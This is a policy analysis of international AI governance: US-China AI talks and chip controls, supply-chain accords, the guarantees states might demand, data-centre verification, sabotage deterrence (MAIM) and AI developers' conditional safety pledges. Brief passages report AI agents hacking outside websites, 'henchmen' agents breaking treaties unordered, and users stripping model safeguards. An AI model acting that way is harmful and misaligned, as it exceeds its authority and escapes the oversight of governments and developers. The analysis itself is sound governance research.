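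On 30 August, a few weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, Yuyuantantian, published conditions for AI talks with the United States. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that its main demand was for the United States to prove, before any "substantive" discussions, that its own AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The account also called for all participants to decide together how to distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition. It often signals official policy, but the Chinese government could disown a post more easily than a diplomat's demand.

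The United States and China announced their agreement on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The agreement provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions rules for American companies.

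The channel is meant for cases where one government could mistake an AI incident for a deliberate attack by the other. AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had recently hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites an article in which the researcher Christopher LaRoche observed that it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack if an agent got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way.

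But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

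VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that the channel was still not operating in mid-November. The two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Reuters' sources did not say why the channel was delayed, so the delay is not evidence that either government was withholding cooperation to get something else.

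Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no written statement from the talks that included this. An oral understanding has no agreed wording, and the public knows about this one only from the US side. It is also much weaker than what many states want in Geneva, because neither government has accepted a legal duty.

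### Did Beijing ask for chips?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. China might plausibly have refused to cooperate on safety until the United States relaxed these controls. This would have been a bargain between two prospective parties, with chip access as a side payment, but it would still show whether a major AI power trades safety cooperation for concessions.

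| Date | What happened in the AI talks | What happened over chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Switzerland | First official talks | China turned the conversation to export controls |
| November 2024 | Agreement on nuclear command and control | No reported concession |
| May 2026 | The two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue | The US trade representative said the leaders' meeting had not covered export controls |
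| September 2026 | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel | Chinese customs was blocking chips that Washington had licensed |
| November 2026 | Promise of more cooperation; reported oral understanding on military decisions | New American restrictions; China threatened countermeasures |

The talks in Switzerland are the best evidence of a link. Beijing has also repeatedly said that "safety" could become another excuse to hold China back. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times opinion article, argues that Chinese officials have watched Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and fear it will use AI safety the same way. In a July speech, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

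Some American proposals combine the two subjects. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China while keeping the restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei was asking China to slow down and accept a permanent disadvantage. Neither response included an offer to slow down in exchange for chips.

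China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip makes it less likely that it is simply demanding access to chips. Washington licensed roughly ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in total. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that few of the chips had reached China by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. China is unlikely to be offering safety cooperation in exchange for chips it is turning away. It could still want something the licences did not cover, such as Nvidia's best chips, chipmaking equipment, or an end to the controls.

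The events of November are more informative because new restrictions came just before planned talks. On or about 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data-centre operators would also need a licence to offer Chinese clients large amounts of computing power. Ganglani (2026) writes in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction".

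China has broken off talks over unrelated disputes before. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Beijing suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues, as well as talks on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. If AI cooperation had depended on chip policy, the announcement would have been an obvious moment to suspend it. Instead, Xi met Trump three days later, and the Chinese account of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI.

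Beijing threatened to retaliate through trade. Its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, and NDTV's report on the warning noted that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would soon end. Restricting minerals would put more pressure on American industry than cancelling talks on AI risk. Minerals are also part of the same negotiation as the chips, since the two governments had suspended some of their export controls under a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

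Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks this separation is useful. He writes that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic channels and should keep them there. But the separation depends on both governments wanting it. In the syndicated report carried by NDTV, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that China needs to stop the "spiral" of new controls and called Trump "Xi's best option". On that view, Beijing may have stayed friendly on AI partly because it hoped for American restraint on chip controls. Such a link would be softer than a demand and very hard for outsiders to detect.

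The public record does not show that Beijing made AI safety cooperation conditional on chip access. Beijing has used safety talks to complain about chip controls, but it then made small agreements without a reported concession. Those agreements required little of either side, and China did not have to reveal how it trains its models or accept a limit on them. When Kimmel polled experts who had taken part in official US-China talks, they gave only two of twelve possible topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Beijing might ask for much more if Washington wanted larger commitments from China.

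### China's objection to Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to make the supply chains behind AI more secure. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with the stated aim of reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit it to apply pressure. China is the obvious example because it is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, averaging roughly 70 per cent of global refining, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard.

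On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other participants: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and for cooperation in enforcing each country's rules on sensitive technology. It also provides for working groups. It does not name China. Tseng reported for The Epoch Times that it refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military or intelligence advantage by acquiring the technology.

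China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected the next day, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive groups or divide along ideological lines. When a reporter asked whether China would raise the declaration with Trump, she said only that the two sides were in communication about the leaders' meeting. She set no condition and announced no reprisal. The threat of countermeasures that week was about the chip rule, a separate American measure.

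China had leverage over several signatories because they depend on minerals it refines, just as Ukraine had leverage when it held the Soviet warheads. But a threat to withhold minerals would have confirmed the signatories' reason for joining. The declaration is also not legally binding, and each participant could carry out its part separately. Even if China had pressured one of them to withdraw, the rest could have continued.

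China has put more effort into building an alternative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and by late November it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Countries can belong to both groups, as Kazakhstan does. Days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister talked about practical cooperation with China. A non-signatory has less to gain from attacking an agreement if it can still work with the countries that signed it.

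The United States may have tried to limit its rival's agreement too. In August there were reports that Washington planned to write to countries that had signed its "AI Opportunity Statement", warning them not to join initiatives whose requirements conflicted with its own. China replied that countries had the right to choose their own partners (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). If the warning was aimed at WAICO, the United States was an outsider using its influence over potential members, much as Greenpeace's campaigner suspected Bush of doing with Putin over Kyoto. In the reported letter, Washington did not offer to accept the other initiatives in return for anything.

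### Which act does each case show?

The four acts are refusing to sign, blocking from inside a consensus process, obstructing through actions, and obstructing while offering to stop in return for a guarantee. The table below has no examples of the fourth.

| Agreement | Who stayed out or resisted | Reason given | Known request in return | What happened to the text | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
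| Seoul blueprint on military AI, 2024 | China; Russia was not invited | China gave none at the time | None | The summit adopted it without China | Refusal to sign |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | United Kingdom and United States | UK: gaps on governance and national security; US: Vance warned against overregulation | None | 62 states, the African Union and the EU signed | Refusal to sign |
| A Coruña principles on military AI, 2026 | United States and China, among others | Unclear | None | 35 of 85 countries endorsed it | Refusal to sign |
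| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Neither leading AI power | Not applicable | None | More than 80 countries endorsed it | None of the four |
| Council of Europe convention, opened 2024 | China, which did not help to draft it | None known | None | Needs any five ratifications, three of them by Council members | Staying out, without a clear refusal |
| Autonomous-weapons talks, November 2026 | Russia and the United States, according to activists | They want more freedom to develop such weapons, according to press reports | Weaker language | Two more years of talks, with no commitment to binding rules | Blocking from inside |
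| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Neither; both are participants | A state-linked account said US companies must be under the same rules | Proof of those rules, before substantive talks | The governments agreed to both; the channel was not operating in mid-November | None of the four; a condition set by a participant |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | China | It opposes exclusive groups | None | Ten states signed | None of the four; an objection |
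| WAICO, 2026 | United States | It reportedly objected to initiatives with conflicting requirements | None | 29 founding members, later 37 | Possibly obstruction, if Washington sent the letter and meant WAICO |

The Chinese post of August 2026 looks most like the tactic, because it attached a condition to talks that the other side wanted. It differs in two ways. China was going to take part in the dialogue, and the condition would not have protected China from attack or bound the United States to defend it. Equal rules for American companies might have reassured China that it was not the only country being restrained, but that concerns fairness more than security.

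Some of the rows could change if more documents became public. Most of what is known about the talks between the United States and China comes from American officials, and the Shenzhen understanding would be unknown if Bessent had not mentioned it on television. A private demand for a guarantee could therefore have gone unnoticed. Such a demand is less likely for the summit declarations, because a state that disliked the text could decline to sign.

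## What guarantees could a state demand over AI, and could they be kept?

No state is known to have made such a demand, so what one might ask for must be inferred from older cases and researchers' proposals. Most of those proposals are for a stricter agreement than any that exists. In one common version, governments cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, because they fear that more powerful systems could escape human control or help someone carry out a catastrophic attack.

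### Three kinds of outsider

A state's bargaining power over an AI agreement would depend mainly on what it contributes to AI development. The United States and China can build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Other states control something the builders need. For example, the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Most states have neither frontier models nor a vital input.

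| Outsider | What it controls | Damage it could do | How its leverage changes | Can others see what it does? | What promise would make it safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1953 | Prisoners and an army | Wreck a truce | Shrinks when the fighting stops | Mostly, though the prisoner release was a surprise | Defence, with American troops present |
| Ukraine, 1992–94 | Warheads on its soil; consent to START I | Delay two arms treaties | Shrinks over years as warheads age and leave | Yes, others could count the missiles | A commitment to defend it, which it did not get |
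| AI state that builds frontier models | Chips, data centres and skilled staff | Overtake states that accept limits | Can grow within months | Large data centres yes, the work inside them hardly | Proof that its rivals are under the same limits |
| AI state that controls an input | Equipment, materials or chip factories | Slow chip production, or supply states that reject the limits | Shrinks slowly as others find substitutes | Fairly well, through exports | Probably defence or secure trade |
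| AI state with neither | Its market, its territory and perhaps a few data centres | Little, unless it hosts banned work | Grows if it obtains chips | Depends on whether anyone is watching | Protection from attack; access to the technology |

In the earlier bargaining model, signatories concede no more than they would lose by going ahead without the outsider. They could hardly go ahead without a frontier state, because a limit gives one of the two leading AI powers little protection if the other ignores it.

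A state that controls an input could slow the production of new chips by withholding it, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. The effect would be gradual, and other states would use the time to look for substitutes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that no single state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips. Several governments could therefore hold out at once, although each would need the others to make anything useful from what it controls.

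States with neither are the easiest to bypass. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that when export controls concentrate AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to help monitor them. But they warned that developers might spread one training run across several smaller data centres, of perhaps 5,000 chips each. A country that merely hosted one of these could then be hard to leave out.

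### Why a frontier state might stay out

Unlike Rhee, who wanted no armistice at all, a frontier state might welcome an AI agreement that restrained only other states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages.

Suppose an outsider needs seven months to reach what the leading signatory can do today. If an agreement halves the leader's rate of progress and the outsider continues at full speed, the outsider catches up after 14 months. More generally, if the leader slows to a fraction s of its former pace, a gap of g months closes after g / (1 − s) months. The outsider would need longer if it had relied partly on copying the leader, since there would be less to copy.

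The seven-month figure comes from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026), an analysis of how states might enter and leave a cap on training compute. Finke assumes that current trends continue and that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He also assumes that both countries join the agreement, so the calculation above shows what China might gain by refusing. He notes that a cap would not stop progress completely, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

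China could exploit American restraint only if the United States accepted limits without it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that either country should hold back only when it can be reasonably sure that its rival faces limits too. If Washington takes the same view, it would not restrain itself after a Chinese refusal. The refusal would then work as a veto, and China could ask for concessions in exchange for lifting it. China would also have its own reason to join if it believed that an uncontrolled AI system could harm it wherever the system was built.

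### How fast an outsider can catch up

In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO members sign, while some states with much weaker but still significant AI capability stay out. This would put the Netherlands inside the agreement and could leave Taiwan, Japan and South Korea outside. He calls the scenario pessimistic because he expects signatories to press everyone else to join. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI systems, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

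Finke then imagines an outsider that was far behind but acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit, and starts building a data centre for them. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the quickest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. He therefore recommends letting parties withdraw on four months' notice, so that they have time to stay ahead. About 70 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 other agreements are longer. His figure assumes that signatories cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up and that construction does not get faster.

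Finke proposes the withdrawal clause largely because of this outsider, and would leave it out if no such state existed. A weak state could therefore shape the agreement, or even bring it down, without demanding anything.

Ukraine's leverage declined over several years, but a state outside an AI agreement could gain leverage in less than one. Signatories that rejected its modest demand might soon face a larger one that is harder to refuse. The outside state would know this too, and might prefer to wait.

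### Checking what happens inside a data centre

Promises about AI are harder to check than promises about missiles. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer-reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm both that the computing a state declares is what it claims to be and that the state is not hiding other large data centres or collections of chips.

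Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. The first uses security features inside AI chips. The next two use devices attached outside the chips: network taps that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. States could start using the human layers soon, but these may fail if everyone involved in a violation is loyal. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. If a state refuses all inspections, national intelligence is the layer most likely to be available, because other governments can use it without that state's permission.

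Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious idea. Each AI chip would come with a secure processor in a tamper-proof case. In the simpler version, the processor could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model. In the stricter version, chips would not run computations that broke a shared set of rules, and any change to the rules would need signatures from all or most participating states. A government that changed its mind could not quickly remove the restrictions from its existing chips. It would have to manufacture new ones without the secure processor, which would give others time to react.

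Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several obstacles. Rivals would have to trust that nobody had hidden a weakness in the design. A chip can measure the size of a computation, but it may not be able to detect whether the result will help defend a computer network or attack one. Factory testing would also miss some tampering. If inspectors took apart one finished device in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. But stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, which the same test would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding.

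*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed to follow orders unless they would breach a particular treaty. Officials who wanted to break the treaty would then need unrestricted agents or people willing to do the work. Attackers might also hijack the agents, and it is difficult to build AI systems that reliably obey any fixed set of constraints.

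A non-signatory would have a further difficulty with all these methods, because it would need the same access as a party to check a promise about the signatories' data centres but would not have accepted a party's duties. The signatories would probably ask to inspect the non-signatory's own data centres in return.

### Protection from AI-enabled attack

A state might ask a stronger one to defend it against attacks that use AI, such as autonomous hacking agents targeting its power grid. This demand is an inference from what Rhee and the Gulf states wanted. The United States could give the guarantee, as could another ally with strong cyber defences or forces able to retaliate. Signatories could also offer a weaker assurance that they would not carry out such attacks themselves.

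A victim would know if its guarantor stood aside during an attack, but it may be much harder to establish who was responsible for the attack. *Treaty-Following AI* warns of "henchmen", loyal agents that break a treaty because doing so helps their government, even though nobody ordered it. Other states would struggle to tell this from a deliberate violation and might assume the government had ordered it. A guarantor that did not want to fight could use the same uncertainty as an excuse. The guarantor and the state it protects could make that harder by agreeing beforehand how to investigate an incident and what evidence would be enough.

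The guarantee would hold through a shift in power as long as the guarantor could still defeat or deter the attacker. If the attacker drew far ahead in AI, the guarantor might decide that honoring the guarantee was too dangerous.

Nuclear-armed states have a more specific fear, that AI will help a rival find their weapons or shoot them down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading AI state could offer a "sovereignty guarantee", a promise not to develop technologies that undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Inspectors could check for a known technology such as advanced missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted in a 1972 treaty that the United States left in 2002. But AI might also produce methods nobody has foreseen. To rule those out, inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research system.

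### A promise not to use an AI lead for coercion

An outsider might instead ask the leader not to use its AI advantage against the outsider. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a strong version of this, a promise by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. This is their own proposal, and no government has publicly made it a condition. A leader could also keep the promise and still use its position to extract trade concessions.

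Only the state with the lead can make this promise. The outsider would notice a breach, but possibly too late to respond, so it would want evidence well before any threat.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why the promise may not last. First, the leader's incentives change as its power grows. Let G be what the leader would gain by coercing the outsider, and let A be the penalty for breaking its word. The leader has reason to keep the promise while A is at least as large as G. If A is 15 and G is 10, the promise holds. If a large AI lead raises G to 100, the promise fails, and A may also shrink because the countries that would have imposed the penalty have become too weak to impose much of one. Second, the leader's intentions may change. A government that means what it promises can lose an election, or find that it likes dominance once it is within reach.

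Spending money to prove good faith can work for an ordinary alliance, but it works badly here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to a leader that plans to keep its word and 120 to one that plans to break it, because the second leader also keeps its chance of domination. The dishonest leader will match whatever the honest one is willing to spend, so the outsider learns nothing from the expense.

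Patell and Guest see more hope in measures that change what the leader can do later. The leader could place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, though the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination. It could also build AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities or refused to use them, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. But users already get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply undo some of its training. A harmless system might also invent something that people could turn into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same restrictions. The outsider would still need to know that the leader had no second, secret system.

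An imperfect promise can be enough, because the outsider will be unsure about several things at once. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that decisive AI superiority is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the leader would then achieve it, and a 50 per cent chance that the leader would use it to destroy the outsider's independence. The overall danger is 10 per cent. If the leader's measures reduce the last probability to 20 per cent, the danger falls to 4 per cent. That would be enough to prevent a war with an outsider that was willing to start one at 5 per cent but not at 4.

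### Access to chips or models

The demand for chips comes closest to something a government has raised in official AI talks. China complained there about American export controls, though it is not known to have made their removal a condition. The states where companies design and make chips could grant access to them through export licences. The United States or China could arrange access to models if the companies that own them agreed.

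The recipient would know at once if deliveries stopped. It would have more trouble noticing if the leader sent it a weaker version of a model and kept the stronger one. FlexHEGs might help by confirming which model was running and how it had scored on tests.

Chips already delivered keep some of their value even if the supplier breaks its promise, as did the weapons South Vietnam received before the Paris accords. But chips age, and those that need a regularly renewed licence stop working if the issuer withholds it. An outsider that accepted such chips might become more dependent on the state it feared.

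Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement that would better survive a shift in power. A developer could send its model to secure chips in another country, where the recipient could use it privately but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The developer could not take the model back. The recipient would keep access to that model but would still need a promise about the next one.

Shared models are one example of what they call a balance-of-power guarantee, which keeps any state from getting too far ahead. Another is a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. The veto's purpose would be to let a lagging state press the leader to slow down or share its technology, and they don't expect states to use it often.

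Leaders and laggards would want different promises. A leader would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could then keep most of its advantage. A laggard that accepts one may later fall far behind, dependent on the leader's goodwill and too weak to renegotiate. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic influence. Rhee similarly tried to get his treaty in 1953 before the fighting stopped.

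Supplying chips is also risky for the signatories. Finke's withdrawal clause exists because an outsider might acquire enough chips to compete, and a side payment in chips could create such a competitor. The signatories would have good reason to insist on chips that report their location or cannot be used in large training runs.

### A share of the benefits

States far behind in AI may care more about missing out on its economic gains than about the details of a cap on training. The research paper *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes sharing AI resources and technology with them as a side payment, which could encourage them to join an agreement. Leading states could provide money, computing time or services such as medical research, and could require their companies to contribute.

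A state outside the agreement that wants a promise it can check should ask for a fixed sum, or for a share of something countable such as computing time. A missed payment of a fixed sum would be obvious. If the promise were a percentage of "the benefits of AI", the parties would keep arguing over how much was owed, because much of the gain would appear as cheaper goods or as higher profits in firms that use AI.

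The main weakness, according to *Treaty-Following AI*, is that the leading state needs the laggard's cooperation less as the gap widens, and can then break its promise to share. AI agents bound to the treaty might make the sharing nearly irrevocable, but only if the government could not simply give the task to a different agent. An older remedy is to make the exchange in stages, as Ukraine did when it traded warheads for reactor fuel. An AI outsider could use this remedy only if it had something to hand over in stages, and many of the states most interested in shared benefits do not.

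### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

An outsider that could not get a believable promise might threaten the other side's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

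*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally strike the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a stand-off could be the default if sabotage turns out to be easy.

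Hendrycks and colleagues also think the threat would give states leverage to demand inspections. A state that said "open your data centres or we will disable them" would be offering to stop obstructing in exchange for something, much as Rhee did. But it would be demanding this of an enemy, like Hezbollah.

A state does not need frontier models to make this threat. Russia, for instance, has nuclear weapons and capable hackers. Aarne and Petrie worry that militarily powerful states that are falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use their strength while that strength still matters. Such a state could have considerable influence over an AI agreement even if its own AI industry is weak.

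Critics doubt that the threat would work as intended. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow one another's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Missed attempts and false alarms could both be dangerous. Suppose a rival is making a dangerous attempt in 5 per cent of years, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 per cent of those years but also in 10 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, only about 30 per cent of alarms would be genuine. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that posed no such danger and still miss one real attempt in five.

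*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, adds a further condition. Rivals must be able to detect and interrupt some stage of progress, and interrupting it must prevent superintelligence. If the decisive step were a new algorithm, for example, destroying a data centre might achieve little.

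Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, since none would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. On this view, governments should try to make the threats more stable. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja say states cannot trust their rivals but do not consider whether a leader could deliberately earn some trust. Experts also disagree about how likely a preventive attack is, and Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range.

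The mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe would give a lagging state similar leverage without explosions, because the state could disable chips through an agreed mechanism. But the veto would require working flexHEGs and the leading state's consent, and a state can threaten sabotage without either. States might also delegate the threat to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that agents could make commitments more credible by carrying them out automatically, but that this could also enable extortion and leave nobody able to stop a crisis.

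A state would struggle to trade a threat of sabotage for a lasting guarantee. The target would have every reason to agree to inspections, protect its data centres while the threat was suspended, and then end the inspections. By then, missiles might be that state's only way to attack the data centres.

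## Can AI developers use the same tactic?

Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models in July 2025, but it still had to obey the EU's AI Act. A state that refuses to join a treaty is not bound by it, but a company must obey the law wherever it does business, whether or not it agrees. Companies also normally cannot sign treaties, so they have no ratification to withhold.

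Developers, too, depend on others to train frontier models. They need advanced chips, a great deal of capital and, eventually, paying customers, and governments can restrict all three. Rhee could threaten to take his army out of the UN Command, but a chief executive who defies his own government has no comparable threat to make.

### What a developer has to bargain with

A developer knows more about its own models than any regulator does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Without such access, outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Unless a law requires access, the company can refuse it or set conditions.

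An AI developer can also withhold products and investment. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would not release some of its models in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. A developer can also try to influence its home government, which can bargain with other states in ways a company cannot.

A government can bypass a developer by passing a law, so the difficulty of bypassing it (k in the earlier bargaining model) is mostly the political difficulty of legislating. The EU had already overcome that difficulty when it adopted the AI Act. In the United States, Congress was still discussing several AI bills in September 2026. Until a law passes, a US safety agreement covers only the companies that choose to join, so each developer has more leverage there than in Europe.

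### Conditions and lobbying

A company's request to a government is a condition for joining an agreement only if the company refuses to join until the request is granted, and would join if it were. By that test, most of what AI developers have asked for is ordinary lobbying.

| What a developer could seek | Who is known to have asked | Condition or lobbying? |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance that rivals will be bound | Anthropic | A condition for slowing its own development |
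| Antitrust protection for coordination | Anthropic and, according to press reports, other AI companies | Partly a condition, because joint limits on pace may be illegal without it |
| Relief from liability or state laws | OpenAI | An offered exchange, though not for joining an agreement that already existed |
| Access to compute | No known request linked to a safety agreement | Lobbying |

OpenAI made its request in a March 2025 submission to the White House. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which the government would learn from AI companies and get access to their technology, and the companies would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. OpenAI was openly offering cooperation in exchange for legal protection, but it was proposing a new arrangement, and nobody else's agreement depended on the government's answer.

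None of these requests is for protection from attack. A developer mainly fears losing money, its lead or a lawsuit, and a government can address those fears more easily than it can promise to fight a war.

### Refusing the European code

The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the act, Euronews (2025) reported. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that he also pointed to a "Stop the Clock" petition signed by 40 large businesses. This was a plain refusal, because he didn't offer to sign if the EU changed the text.

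TechInformed reports that Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter and criticized the rest for "overreach". The European Commission says xAI must show by other means that it meets the act's transparency and copyright requirements, so signing only one chapter did not change the company's legal duties.

Neither company stopped the code. About 26 others signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to another Euronews report. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, including to Meta. Companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The EU was in effect offering a small incentive for signing, which Meta gave up by holding out.

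Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. The EU is not known to have offered the company anything to persuade it to sign.

### When Anthropic will slow down

Anthropic has said more than Meta or xAI about what would make it accept restraint. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached a more dangerous level. It dropped this promise in February 2026.

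Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models could need. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

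The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes some of the company's promises depend on its rivals. It applies the strongest of these promises to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
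| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
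| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

The word "all" in the second row gives every close competitor some influence over Anthropic. A single careless competitor can release Anthropic from its promise to delay, even unintentionally and without asking for anything. The weak outsider in Finke's analysis of training caps has a similar effect.

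In a June 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). This is a demand for assurance about rivals, and Anthropic would give up something valuable if it got that assurance. But there was no agreement for Anthropic to obstruct, and it was stating the terms on which it would help make one.

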